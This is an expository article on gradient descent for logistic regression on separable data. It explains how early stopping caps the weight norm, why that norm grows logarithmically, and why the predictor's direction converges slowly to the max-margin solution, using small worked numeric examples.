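# Early stopping of gradient descent on the logistic loss as control of the predictor's norm

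## Linear predictors, the logistic loss and the meaning of the norm

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. Logistic regression chooses the weights by minimising the logistic loss on a set of labelled examples. In machine learning this is usually done with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Their proportions change quickly at first, but after that, further training resembles multiplying all of them by a larger and larger number. Early stopping means halting after a finite number of steps and keeping the current weights, so it acts much like a cap on their size.

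A simulation by Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, illustrates the claim. Bao ran gradient descent on two data sets, one with a wider gap between the classes than the other. In both runs, the direction of the weight vector nearly settled early in training, while its length kept slowly increasing. Later training therefore roughly multiplies the weight vector by a scalar, though its direction keeps changing slightly. Bao used the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss and simpler to analyze.

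### Four points in the plane

An input x is a list of numbers, and its label y is either +1 or −1. A linear predictor is a weight vector w that gives x the score w·x (their inner product) and predicts the sign of that score. Many predictors also add a constant to the score, but an extra feature that always equals 1 has the same effect, and the theory mostly omits the constant.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) illustrate the main theorem of *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* with points in the plane. The four points nearest the boundary between the classes make a training set small enough to work through by hand. The inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have the label +1, and their negatives, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), have the label −1.

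The weight vector w = (0.5, 0.5) gives the first two inputs a score of 1 and the other two a score of −1, so it classifies all four correctly. The product of the label and the score, m = y(w·x), is positive exactly when the prediction is right, and for this w it equals 1 on every example. A training set is separable when some weight vector makes m positive on every example.

The norm of w, written ‖w‖, is its Euclidean length, which is about 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5). Dividing w by its norm gives its direction u, a vector of length 1. The margin of a direction is the smallest value of y(u·x) over the training set, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The direction of (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of √2, or about 1.41. The direction (1, 0) also separates the four points, but its margin is only 0.5. The largest margin of any direction is written γ, and the direction that achieves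 it is called the max-margin direction. For these points, it is the direction of (0.5, 0.5). The hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method, finds the same direction by choosing the shortest w with m ≥ 1 on every example. For the four points, that vector is (0.5, 0.5), and its norm is 1/γ.

The logistic loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the training loss L(w) is the average over the training set. The formula comes from a probability model in which a predictor with score w·x assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) to the label +1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the label that occurred. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) point out in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that assigning probability 0 to a label that occurs gives an infinite loss.

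Gradient descent starts here at w = 0 and repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes of L in each weight. For the logistic loss, each example moves w along yx with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m), and the update averages these contributions. At w = 0 each strength is one half, so with η = 1 the first step on the four points takes w to exactly (0.5, 0.5). The next two steps take it to (0.77, 0.77) and (0.95, 0.95). Because the four points are symmetrical, w has the max-margin direction from the first step, and only its norm changes, from 0.71 to 1.09 to 1.34. The strengths shrink as m grows, so each step is shorter than the last and the norm eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. On less regular data, the direction also turns slowly towards the max-margin direction.

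### Multiplying the weights by a constant

Any nonzero weight vector is the product of its norm and its direction, so we can change the norm while keeping the direction fixed. Suppose a new input (−0.5, −0.5) has the label +1, although it lies well inside the region of the −1 class. The predictor (0.5, 0.5) gives it a score of −0.5 and so misclassifies it. The table shows what happens to this example and the training example (0.5, 1.5) when we multiply the weights by a factor c.

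| c | Norm of w | Loss on (0.5, 1.5), classified correctly | Stated probability of its label | Loss on (−0.5, −0.5), misclassified | Stated probability of its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.313 | 73.1% | 0.974 | 37.8% |
| 5 | 3.54 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 2.579 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 14.14 | 0.000000002 | 99.9999998% | 10.000 | 0.005% |

The predicted classes are the same in every row because multiplying a score by a positive factor doesn't change its sign. The loss on the correctly classified example falls roughly as e^(−cm) and is practically zero by c = 20. The loss on the misclassified example approaches c times the size of the original negative score, here 0.5c, so it grows roughly linearly with c.

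Physicists and machine-learning engineers call this operation a change of temperature. Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting a trained classifier's confidence, multiplies its scores by a constant β, the inverse temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the two extremes. As β goes to 0, the predicted probabilities become equal across classes, and as β grows without limit, the probability of the most probable class goes to 1. For a linear predictor, multiplying the scores by β is the same as multiplying w by β. Dividing the scores of w = (0.5, 0.5) by a temperature of 0.2 therefore reproduces the second row of the table, and a temperature of 0.05 reproduces the third.

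The norm of the true weight vector also measures how noisy the labels are. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) studies a model in which this vector generates each label at random through the logistic formula, and its norm is the inverse temperature. At norm 0 every label is a coin flip, and at infinite norm the label depends only on which side of the boundary the input lies. For normally distributed inputs, the paper shows that the true direction misclassifies at most a fraction of about 0.8 divided by the norm, which is 16% of examples at norm 5 and 4% at norm 20. A trained predictor whose norm is far above the true one therefore gives probabilities suited to much less noisy labels, even if its direction is perfect.

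Work on neural networks gives some evidence that the norm acts through the scale of the scores. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues this for weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of a norm penalty, and compares weight decay to a temperature on the output probabilities. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tests a similar idea experimentally. Grokking is a delay between when a network fits its training data and when it starts to succeed on new data. Clamping the weight norm 15% above a baseline made this delay 3.4 times as long. Across a grid of norms and temperatures, the delay depended on the resulting scale of the scores. These networks are not linear predictors, so the result supports the temperature reading only by analogy.

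### Two ways of counting errors

The zero-one error, the share of examples that a predictor gets wrong, doesn't depend on the predictor's norm, while the logistic loss depends on both direction and norm. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that, when labels follow the logistic model, the excess zero-one error (the amount above the lowest attainable) is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss on new data. A predictor with nearly optimal logistic loss therefore has nearly optimal zero-one error. The converse is false, because multiplying the best weight vector by a million leaves its zero-one error at the minimum but makes its expected logistic loss enormous.

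Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that its loss and error on held-out images moved in opposite directions. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Over the same period, the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. They attribute the rising loss to the growing norm, which increases the loss on the images the network still misclassifies. Whether longer training has made a predictor worse can therefore depend on whether a user cares about loss or error.

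### Why separable data have no best weight vector

If w separates the training set, then m is positive on every example, and multiplying w by any number above 1 lowers every term of the training loss. So no separating vector can minimise the loss. Soudry and colleagues give a short proof that no vector can, including those that misclassify examples. Let v be any separating vector. At any w, each example contributes −y(v·x)/(1 + e^m) to the slope of the loss in the direction v, and every contribution is negative. The slope is therefore never zero, so gradient descent cannot come to rest at any finite point. The loss tends to 0 and the norm of w to infinity.

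Statisticians studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because the minimiser of the training loss is also the maximum likelihood estimate in logistic regression. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a classical theorem of Albert and Anderson that a finite estimate exists only when the classes overlap. Overlap means that every nonzero weight vector classifies at least one example strictly correctly and at least one strictly incorrectly. There is therefore also no finite estimate when some weight vector separates the classes but leaves a few examples exactly on the boundary.

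Adding the awkward example from the table to the training set makes the classes overlap, so no weight vector gets every example right. The weights must have a positive sum to get both (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) right, but a negative sum to give (−0.5, −0.5) a positive score. In every direction, the loss on some example eventually grows linearly, so the training loss has a minimum, at roughly w = (1.13, 1.13) with a norm of 1.60. The average loss on the five examples is 0.445 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.361 at the minimum, then rises to 0.521 at five times (0.5, 0.5) and 2.0 at twenty times. Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding fact for temperature scaling. A single best temperature exists if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the data used to set the temperature. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to zero, which they regard as a warning that the sample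 was probably too small.

Least squares minimises the squared gap between the score and the label, so unlike the logistic loss it penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. On the four original points, the weight vector (0.5, 0.5) hits every label exactly and has a squared error of zero. Five times that vector has a squared error of 16 on each example, and twenty times has 361. With more features than examples there may be many exact fits, and gradient descent then converges to the one nearest its starting point, as Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. If it starts from zero, that is the shortest exact fit. Gradient descent on least squares therefore converges to a finite weight vector, whereas on the logistic loss, with separable data like these, the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges.

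A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Wu and colleagues note that the sum has exactly one minimiser for every positive λ, even when the training loss alone has none. On the four points, the minimiser is (0.5, 0.5) when λ is about 0.54, (2.5, 2.5) when λ is about 0.0027, and (10, 10) when λ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why a limit on the norm limits the fitting of noise

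Data with many features are often separable, even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, every assignment of labels can be matched exactly by some weight vector. Fewer features can be enough. Candès and Sur, extending a result of Cover, show that when the inputs are normally distributed and the labels are fair coin flips, large samples are almost certainly separable once the number of features exceeds half the number of examples. If each label is instead +1 with probability 90%, the threshold drops to about a quarter of the number of examples.

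A standard measure of the capacity of a family of predictors is how well it can fit such random labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that only a very large family can fit all kinds of random labels. For linear predictors, *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this capacity increases with the norm of the weights and the length of the inputs, and decreases with the number of examples. Formal complexity bounds quantify this relation, but the mechanism can be seen in two dimensions.

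If we add a different contrary example to the original four points, the input (0.5, −1.5) with the label +1, the data are still separable, but the largest margin drops from 1.41 to 0.5 and the max-margin direction rotates by 45 degrees to (1, 0). Giving every example an m of at least 1 now requires a norm of 2 instead of 0.71. A predictor with norm 2 can reduce the loss on each of the four original examples to 0.057, but once the fifth is included, at least one example must have a loss of 0.313 or higher.

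A limit on the norm changes which direction has the lowest loss. It does not prevent a predictor from classifying the odd example correctly, since the vector (0.01, 0) has a tiny norm and classifies all five correctly. When the norm must stay small, all the examples count about equally, and the best direction is close to the average of the vectors yx, which is (0.9, 0.5). That direction misclassifies the odd example but has a lower loss on the other four. Turning to classify the fifth correctly lowers the total loss only when the vector is long enough that its loss on the four is already close to zero. Gradient descent from zero with η = 1 shows the same change on these points. It misclassifies the odd example after each of its first four steps and classifies it correctly after the fifth, when the norm reaches 1.43.

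## How the norm grows with the number of steps

In the last example, gradient descent classified the odd point correctly only once the norm of w reached 1.43. To limit the norm by stopping early, we need to know what norm a given number of steps produces. We can calculate this exactly for a training set with a single example, which shows the general pattern. The norm grows in proportion to the number of steps at first, and later only with their logarithm.

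### One training example

Let the only input be x = 1, with label +1. The weight w is then a single number, and the margin γ is 1. Since m = w, each step of gradient descent adds η/(1 + e^w) to w.

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. In this limit w moves continuously, so calculus can replace the step-by-step sum. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, describes gradient flow as a useful idealisation that nobody can implement precisely. Here, w starts at 0 at time t = 0 and changes at the rate w′ = 1/(1 + e^w). Gradient descent with η = 1 covers about one unit of this time per step.

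Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w gives (1 + e^w)w′ = 1. The left side is the rate of change of w + e^w, so that quantity rises by exactly 1 per unit of time. It equals 1 at the start, which gives the solution

w + e^w = t + 1.

While w is close to 0, e^w is about 1 + w, so w is about t/2. Once w is large, e^w is far bigger than w, so w is about ln t.

| Time t | w | t/2 | ln t | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
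| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.669 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 5 | 2.30 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 50 | 4.61 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 500 | 6.91 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 500,000 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

The size of the example's gradient, 1/(1 + e^w), is also the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong label. It falls from one half at the start to about 0.001 at t = 1,000. For large w it is almost exactly e^(−w), so each further unit of w takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The weight reaches 5 at t = 152, 10 at about t = 22,000 and 20 at about t = 485 million. For large w the loss is also close to e^(−w), so it falls like 1/t.

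### A smaller margin

Now let the input be x = γ instead of 1, still with the label +1. The margin is then γ, and m = γw. The weight changes at the rate γ/(1 + e^(γw)), and m therefore changes at the rate γ²/(1 + e^m). This is the earlier equation with time running γ² times as fast, so m + e^m = γ²t + 1. For large t, m is about ln(γ²t), and

w ≈ ln(γ²t)/γ.

The speed contains one factor of γ because the gradient is proportional to the input, and another because each unit of w adds γ to m.

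With γ = 0.1, w is 0.49 at t = 10, 21.8 at t = 1,000 and 92.1 at t = 1,000,000. It is smaller than in the run with γ = 1 at first, nearly equal at t = 100 (4.43 against 4.57), and much larger later. A small margin slows the fitting but eventually produces a much longer weight vector, because the same score needs a larger weight.

Long inputs can have a small margin too. Take two examples whose vectors yx are (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each of length 1. When gradient descent starts from zero, their second components cancel, and w moves along the first axis just as it does for the single input 0.1. In larger data sets, the margin likewise measures how large a component the vectors yx share in one direction.

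### Changes of length and changes of direction

With two or more features, w can turn as well as grow. Write r for its norm and u for its direction, so that w = ru. Under gradient flow w has the velocity −∇L(w), and Bao splits this velocity into two parts:

- The radial part, r′ = −u·∇L, changes the length.
- The tangential part, u′ = −(1/r)P∇L, changes the direction. Here P removes from a vector whatever points along u.

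Because of the factor 1/r, the same sideways push turns a long vector more slowly than a short one. A push of 0.1 per unit of time rotates a vector of norm 2 at about 3 degrees per unit of time, but one of norm 20 at only about 0.3 degrees. During training the gradient shrinks and r grows, and both changes slow the turning. This explains why the direction nearly settled early in Bao's simulation while the norm kept rising.

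We can split w into a norm and a direction only after it has left the origin, because a zero vector has no direction. The first gradient step moves w in the direction of the average of the vectors yx.

### Bounds for any separable data

For a general training set there is no simple formula for the norm, but a short calculation bounds it above and below by logarithmic functions of the number of steps. The calculation uses the exponential loss, e^(−m), which nearly equals the logistic loss when m is large. Suppose that every input has norm at most 1, that the data are separable with largest margin γ, and that w starts at zero, where the average loss L is 1. The derivation follows Bao, who presents these bounds as known results with concise proofs.

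**The size of the gradient.** Each of the n examples contributes e^(−m)yx/n to −∇L. The loss L is the sum of the factors e^(−m)/n, so dividing −∇L by L leaves a weighted average of the vectors yx, in which the examples with the smallest m weigh most. An average of vectors no longer than 1 is itself no longer than 1. It can't be shorter than γ either, because every yx has a component of at least γ along the max-margin direction, and so does their average. Hence

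γL ≤ ‖∇L‖ ≤ L.

**The loss.** Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which by the previous line lies between γ²L² and L². The quantity 1/L then rises at a rate between γ² and 1, since its rate of change is −L′/L². It starts at 1, so after time t it lies between 1 + γ²t and 1 + t. Turning the fractions over gives

1/(1 + t) ≤ L ≤ 1/(1 + γ²t).

The loss gives a lower bound on ‖w‖. The inputs have norm at most 1, so no example's m can exceed ‖w‖. Each example's loss is therefore at least e^(−‖w‖), and so is the average loss L. Taking logarithms gives ‖w‖ ≥ ln(1/L) ≥ ln(1 + γ²t).

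**The norm from above.** The weight vector moves at speed ‖∇L‖, which is at most L and hence at most 1/(1 + γ²t). Its norm cannot exceed the distance it has travelled, and adding up this maximum speed from time 0 to t gives ln(1 + γ²t)/γ². Together,

ln(1 + γ²t) ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ln(1 + γ²t)/γ².

For γ = 1 the two sides coincide. For γ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000 they are 9.2 and 921. For the two examples (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) under the exponential loss, the predictor's norm is exactly ln(1 + γ²t)/γ, or about 92.1, which lies between the two sides.

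### The long-run rate

A single factor of 1/γ is correct for all separable data in the long run. The proof of the upper bound uses an argument from *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. ln(1/L) rises at the rate ‖∇L‖²/L, which is at least γ‖∇L‖ because ‖∇L‖ is at least γL. Since w moves at speed ‖∇L‖, ln(1/L) rises by at least γ for every unit of distance that w travels. So γ‖w‖ is at most ln(1/L), and the lower bound on the loss then gives ‖w‖ ≤ ln(1 + t)/γ.

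For the lower half, no single example can have a loss above nL, so every m is at least ln(1/L) − ln n, and therefore at least ln(1 + γ²t) − ln n. The smallest m is at most γ‖w‖, because no direction has a margin above γ. So

(ln(1 + γ²t) − ln n)/γ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ln(1 + t)/γ.

As t grows, ln n and ln γ² become negligible beside ln t, and both sides approach ln(t)/γ.

Soudry and colleagues prove a more detailed formula with the same rate. It also covers the logistic loss and any starting point, provided the step size is small enough. In this formula, w equals ŵ ln t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine and has norm 1/γ. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than ln ln t in the rest.

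At realistic training times, ln(t)/γ only roughly predicts the norm. With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, the two bounds above are 23 and 138. Because ln t is only 13.8 at that point, even a bounded remainder can be a large share of the norm.

### The same bounds for the logistic loss

The logistic loss differs from the exponential loss mainly on misclassified examples, where it can be large but its slope with respect to the margin never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The gradient can therefore be small relative to the loss, so Bao's lower bound on the gradient's size contains an extra factor for the logistic loss. For a zero start and n examples, that factor is (1 − 2^(−n))/(n ln 2), which is 0.72 for one example but only 0.0014 for 1,000. This is pessimistic for most of training because it uses the initial loss and allows for a single example carrying all of it. The same calculation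 with the current loss gives a factor close to 1 once the total loss over all examples is well below 1.

Shamir's upper bound on the norm avoids the factor because its main step needs only convexity, which the logistic loss also has. Let v be any vector whose loss is no higher than the loss L that gradient flow has reached at time t. Convexity implies that the distance from w to v has not increased up to that time. It started at ‖v‖, so it is still at most ‖v‖, and the norm of w is at most 2‖v‖. One such v points in the max-margin direction and has length ln(1/L)/γ. It gives every example an m of at least ln(1/L), and hence a logistic loss of at most L. The norm of w is therefore at most 2 ln(1/L)/γ.

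For the logistic loss from a zero start, Bao shows that L is at least 1/(1.44 + t). Combining the two results gives ‖w‖ ≤ 2 ln(t + 1.44)/γ for any number of examples. This bound is about twice the long-run rate.

### Why step size times number of steps is the clock

Gradient descent takes steps of a finite size η. One step moves w by −η∇L(w), and gradient flow moves it by nearly the same amount in time η if the gradient hardly changes along the way. From here on, t counts steps, and ηt replaces continuous time.

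For the single example with x = 1, ten steps of size 1 bring w to 2.26, and a hundred steps of size 0.1 bring it to 2.19. Both runs have ηt = 10, and gradient flow run for time 10 gives 2.18. Ten steps of size 0.1 reach only 0.45, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the norm unless the step size is also known. Gradient descent reaches a slightly larger w than the flow because each step uses the gradient at its starting point, which is larger in magnitude than the gradient further along.

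Bao proves that the loss and norm bounds carry over to gradient descent, up to constant factors, with ηt in place of continuous time. The proof assumes a nonzero starting vector and a step size η of at most a small constant times γ². Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, start from zero and allow any step size up to 1, for both losses. They also prove that the norm grows like ln t when the step size is constant. Their lower bound depends on the sum of the step sizes, which takes the place of ηt when η varies from step to step. If the j-th step has size 1/√j, the sizes of a million steps sum to about 2,000, and the single example reaches a weight of about 7.6, instead of 13.8 with a constant step size of 1.

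Wu and colleagues also use ηt to measure the length of training in their simulations. This measure fails when η is large. With η = 100, the first step on the single example moves w to 50, a value that gradient flow reaches only after about 5 × 10²¹ units of time.

The norm's logarithmic growth comes from the choice of time scale. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* shows that gradient flow on ln L follows the same path as gradient flow on L, at a different speed. For the exponential loss, the flow on ln L has velocity −∇L/L, with length between γ and 1, so after a time s the norm is between γs and s. With x = 1, a million units of ordinary time correspond to 13.8 units of this rescaled time. Gradient descent can imitate the rescaled flow by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks, and Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that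 such steps speed up the approach to the largest margin.

### What logarithmic growth means for stopping

Since ln(t²) = 2 ln t, squaring the number of steps only doubles the norm in the long run. In the table, w grows from 6.90 to 13.82 as the time increases from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units. Doubling w again would require increasing the time to a trillion units.

Stopping time therefore controls the norm coarsely early in training and very finely later. With η = 1, the first step on the single example takes w from 0 to 0.5 and the second takes it to 0.88, so no stopping time gives a weight of 0.7. After 1,000 steps, one more step adds 0.001. A smaller step size allows values between those early steps. Stopping 10% later raises w by about 9% at t = 1, by 1.4% at t = 1,000 and by 0.7% at t = 1,000,000, so a mistake in the stopping time matters most when the desired norm is small.

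The same stopping time can also give very different norms on different data. Training on the single input x = 0.1 reaches a norm of 50 in about 15,000 units of time, but with x = 1 it would take infeasibly long using small steps.

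## Which direction the predictor turns towards

On separable data, the number of steps affects the direction of w as well as its norm. The long-run theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which gave the growth rate of the norm, also determines the direction that w approaches:

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and ρ(t) is the remainder. The term ŵ ln t outgrows ρ(t), so the direction of w approaches the direction of ŵ, which is the max-margin direction. The theorem requires a step size below 2/(βσ²). Here β is the largest curvature of the loss (1/4 for the logistic loss) and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. This limit applies to a loss summed over the examples, and averaging over n examples makes it n times as large.

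The four symmetrical points with the odd example (0.5, −1.5), label +1, added to them show the turning. Their max-margin direction is (1, 0), their largest margin is 0.5, and ŵ = (2, 0). The step size limit is about 4.6, so η = 1 is safe. Gradient descent from zero gives these values:

| Steps | w | Norm | Angle to the max-margin direction | Margin of the current direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
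| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.51 | 29.1° | −0.29 |
| 10 | (1.98, 0.39) | 2.02 | 11.2° | 0.20 |
| 100 | (5.35, 0.25) | 5.35 | 2.7° | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | (9.88, 0.23) | 9.88 | 1.35° | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | (23.7, 0.23) | 23.7 | 0.56° | 0.49 |

### Why the examples with the smallest margin decide the limit

Late in training, each example moves w along yx with a strength close to e^(−m). Suppose the direction of w settles. An example with margin a in that direction then has a strength of about e^(−ra), where r is the norm of w. For two examples with margins of 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio of the second strength to the first is e^(−r), which is 0.37 at norm 1 and 0.00005 at norm 10. The examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, therefore eventually supply almost the whole gradient. The predictor w is its starting point plus the sum of all the gradient steps. The starting point and the early steps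 become negligible as the norm grows, so the limiting direction is a combination of the support vectors' yx with non-negative coefficients.

Only the max-margin direction has this property. Let ŵ be the limiting direction, rescaled so that its smallest m is 1. Then ŵ is a sum of terms α·yx, where every α is at least zero and α is zero for every example with m above 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the hard-margin problem, and they imply that no vector giving every example an m of at least 1 is shorter than ŵ. Let v be any other such vector. The inner product v·ŵ is the sum of the α's, each multiplied by the m that v gives to its example, so it is at least the sum of the α's. That sum equals ‖ŵ‖², because every example with a positive α has m = 1 under ŵ. Hence v·ŵ is at least ‖ŵ‖², and v cannot be shorter than ŵ.

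In the five-point example, two points have yx = (0.5, 1.5) and one has yx = (0.5, −1.5). With coefficients 1, 1 and 2, they add up to (2, 0). The third point gets twice the weight because its second coordinate has to cancel those of the other two.

This argument assumes that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues remove the assumption by guessing the solution and bounding the error of the guess. Their short version of the proof uses gradient flow on the exponential loss, summed over the examples. The guess is ŵ ln t + w̃, where w̃ is a fixed vector. A support vector then has m = ln t + w̃·yx, so its strength is e^(−w̃·yx)/t. If w̃ makes e^(−w̃·yx) equal to α for every support vector, their contributions add up to exactly ŵ/t. This is the velocity of ŵ ln t, which is why the theorem contains a logarithm.

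Now let q(t) be the difference between the true w and the guess. Two effects act on its length:

- **Support vectors.** If q raises the m of a support vector, that example's strength drops below the planned value, and if q lowers the m, the strength rises above it. In both cases the change pulls q back or leaves its length alone.
- **All other examples.** Under ŵ they have an m of at least some θ greater than 1, so their strength falls at least as fast as t^(−θ), apart from a constant factor. Added up over all time, this gives a finite amount. In the five-point example θ is 3.

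The length of q therefore stays bounded, and so does ρ. For finite steps and the logistic loss, the proof has more error terms but the same structure.

### When the remainder converges

The remainder ρ(t) could be bounded without converging. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all data sets, it converges if the support vectors span the same space as the whole training set. Every gradient is a combination of the vectors yx, so under this condition w moves only in directions that the support vectors can correct. Without the condition, the other examples can give w a component orthogonal to all the support vectors, which later training does not remove. This component stays finite, so it doesn't change the limiting direction, but its size depends on the starting point and early training.

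With an average loss over n examples, the limit of ρ(t) solves (η/n)e^(−w̃·yx) = α for every support vector. For the five points and η = 1 the solution is about (−3.91, 0.23), so at large t

w ≈ (2 ln t − 3.91, 0.23).

The first component is 23.7 at t = 1,000,000, while ŵ ln t alone would give 27.6. The second component is ln(2)/3, the sideways shift at which one example balances two.

By this equation, doubling the step size η adds ŵ ln 2 to w̃, because every support vector has m = 1 under ŵ. The long-run formula therefore depends on η and t only through ŵ ln(ηt), so the optimisation time ηt plays the same role in the limit as in the early steps.

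### Degenerate data

In some data sets, a support vector lies exactly at the smallest margin but has a coefficient of zero, so ŵ can be built without it. The equation for w̃ then has no solution, because it would require an exponential to equal zero.

Two examples with yx equal to (1, 0) and (1, 1) show how slowly the direction can converge. The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (1, 0), which gives both examples a margin of 1 and equals the first example's yx. The second example keeps increasing w₂, and the first does not oppose it. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero, dividing the speeds of the two components gives the exact relation e^(w₂) + w₂ = w₁ + 1. Since w₁ grows like ln t, w₂ grows like ln ln t. The direction is still 10.6 degrees from its limit at t = 1,000,000 and 6.8 degrees away at t = 1 trillion.

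Soudry and colleagues cover all such cases by repeating the construction. They take the support vectors with zero coefficients, remove the part of each that lies in the span of the other support vectors, and find the hard-margin solution for what is left. They multiply this solution by ln ln t. If some coefficients are still zero, they repeat the step with ln ln ln t, and so on until none are. The predictor minus all these terms stays bounded.

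If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the data set is degenerate with probability zero. But data that are close to degenerate can behave in much the same way for a long time. For example, replacing (1, 1) with (1.01, 1) makes it an ordinary example with a larger margin, so by the theorem, we can ignore it in the limit. However, the change only multiplies its effect by e^(−0.01w₁), which is still about 0.88 at t = 1,000,000.

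### A constant term and several classes

If an extra feature supplies a constant term in the score, gradient descent finds the vector that is shortest when the constant counts towards its length. The usual support vector machine leaves the constant out of the length, so its boundary can be different.

For more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector and the loss is the cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues prove that on almost all separable data each vector again grows as a fixed vector times ln t plus a bounded remainder. The fixed vectors solve a multi-class support vector machine, which means they have the smallest total squared length for which the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1 on every example.

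### How slowly the direction converges

The theorem gives the long-run rates below. The last column shows what each rate alone implies when t rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

| Quantity | Almost all separable data | Degenerate data | Change from t = 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1/t | 1/t | falls to a thousandth |
| Norm of w | ln t | ln t | doubles |
| Distance between the direction and its limit | 1/ln t | ln ln t / ln t | halves |
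| One minus the cosine of the angle | 1/(ln t)² | (ln ln t / ln t)² | falls to a quarter |
| Shortfall of the margin below γ | 1/ln t | 1/ln t | halves |

If the directional error is C/ln t, reaching an error of ε takes e^(C/ε) steps, which Vardi describes as exponential in one over the error. Halving the error requires doubling ln t, which squares the number of steps.

On the five points, the angle is 1.35 degrees after 1,000 steps. It reaches half of that after about 130,000 steps and a quarter after about 2.3 billion. The first halving takes fewer than a million steps because the long component of w, which has to double, is 2 ln t − 3.91. The training loss on these points is about 4/t, so at these three step counts it is about 0.004, 0.00003 and 0.000000002. So a loss near zero doesn't imply that the direction has reached its limit.

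The rate 1/ln t cannot be improved for gradient descent in general. Soudry and colleagues show this with a single data point, x = (1, 0), and a starting vector with a nonzero second component. Every gradient lies along the first axis, so the second component never changes, while the first grows like ln t. Starting from (0, 1), gradient flow on the exponential loss is still 4.1 degrees from the limit direction at t = 1,000,000. Gradient descent on the five points has the same rate from a zero start.

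Nacson and colleagues find that, within a broad family of losses, the exponential tail gives the best margin rate for a fixed step size. Changing the algorithm improves the rate more than changing the loss. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises the known rates for the margin's shortfall as 1/t for gradient descent with normalised gradients and ln t/t² for accelerated methods. Other optimisers can also converge to a different direction. Adam without its stability constant maximises a margin based on the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) reports that Muon with exact orthogonalisation maximises a spectral-norm margin.

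### Longer training is not only rescaling

The accuracy of approximating further training as rescaling depends on how long training has already run. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions, turning the boundary by θ degrees changes the predicted class of a fraction θ/180 of them.

On the five points, the direction turns by about 28 degrees between step 1 and step 1,000, which changes the prediction for about 15% of such inputs. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 it turns by only 0.8 degrees, which changes 0.4% of predictions. Over those later steps the norm grows by a factor of 2.4, so the predicted probabilities become much more extreme. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the probability of the label +1 rises from 99.4% to 99.9994%. Rescaling therefore describes this run well only after step 1,000. On the degenerate pair of examples, the rotation remains noticeable for much longer.

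The predictor can make good predictions before it converges to the max-margin direction. Vardi cites Shamir's result that gradient descent reaches a sufficiently large margin on most training examples long before it approaches that direction.

### Rough alignment early in training

Bao studies how soon w roughly aligns with the max-margin direction. The paper measures misalignment by V, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. V is 0 at perfect alignment, 1 at a right angle and 2 when w points the opposite way. The main analysis concerns gradient flow on the exponential loss, with inputs of norm at most 1 and a nonzero starting vector.

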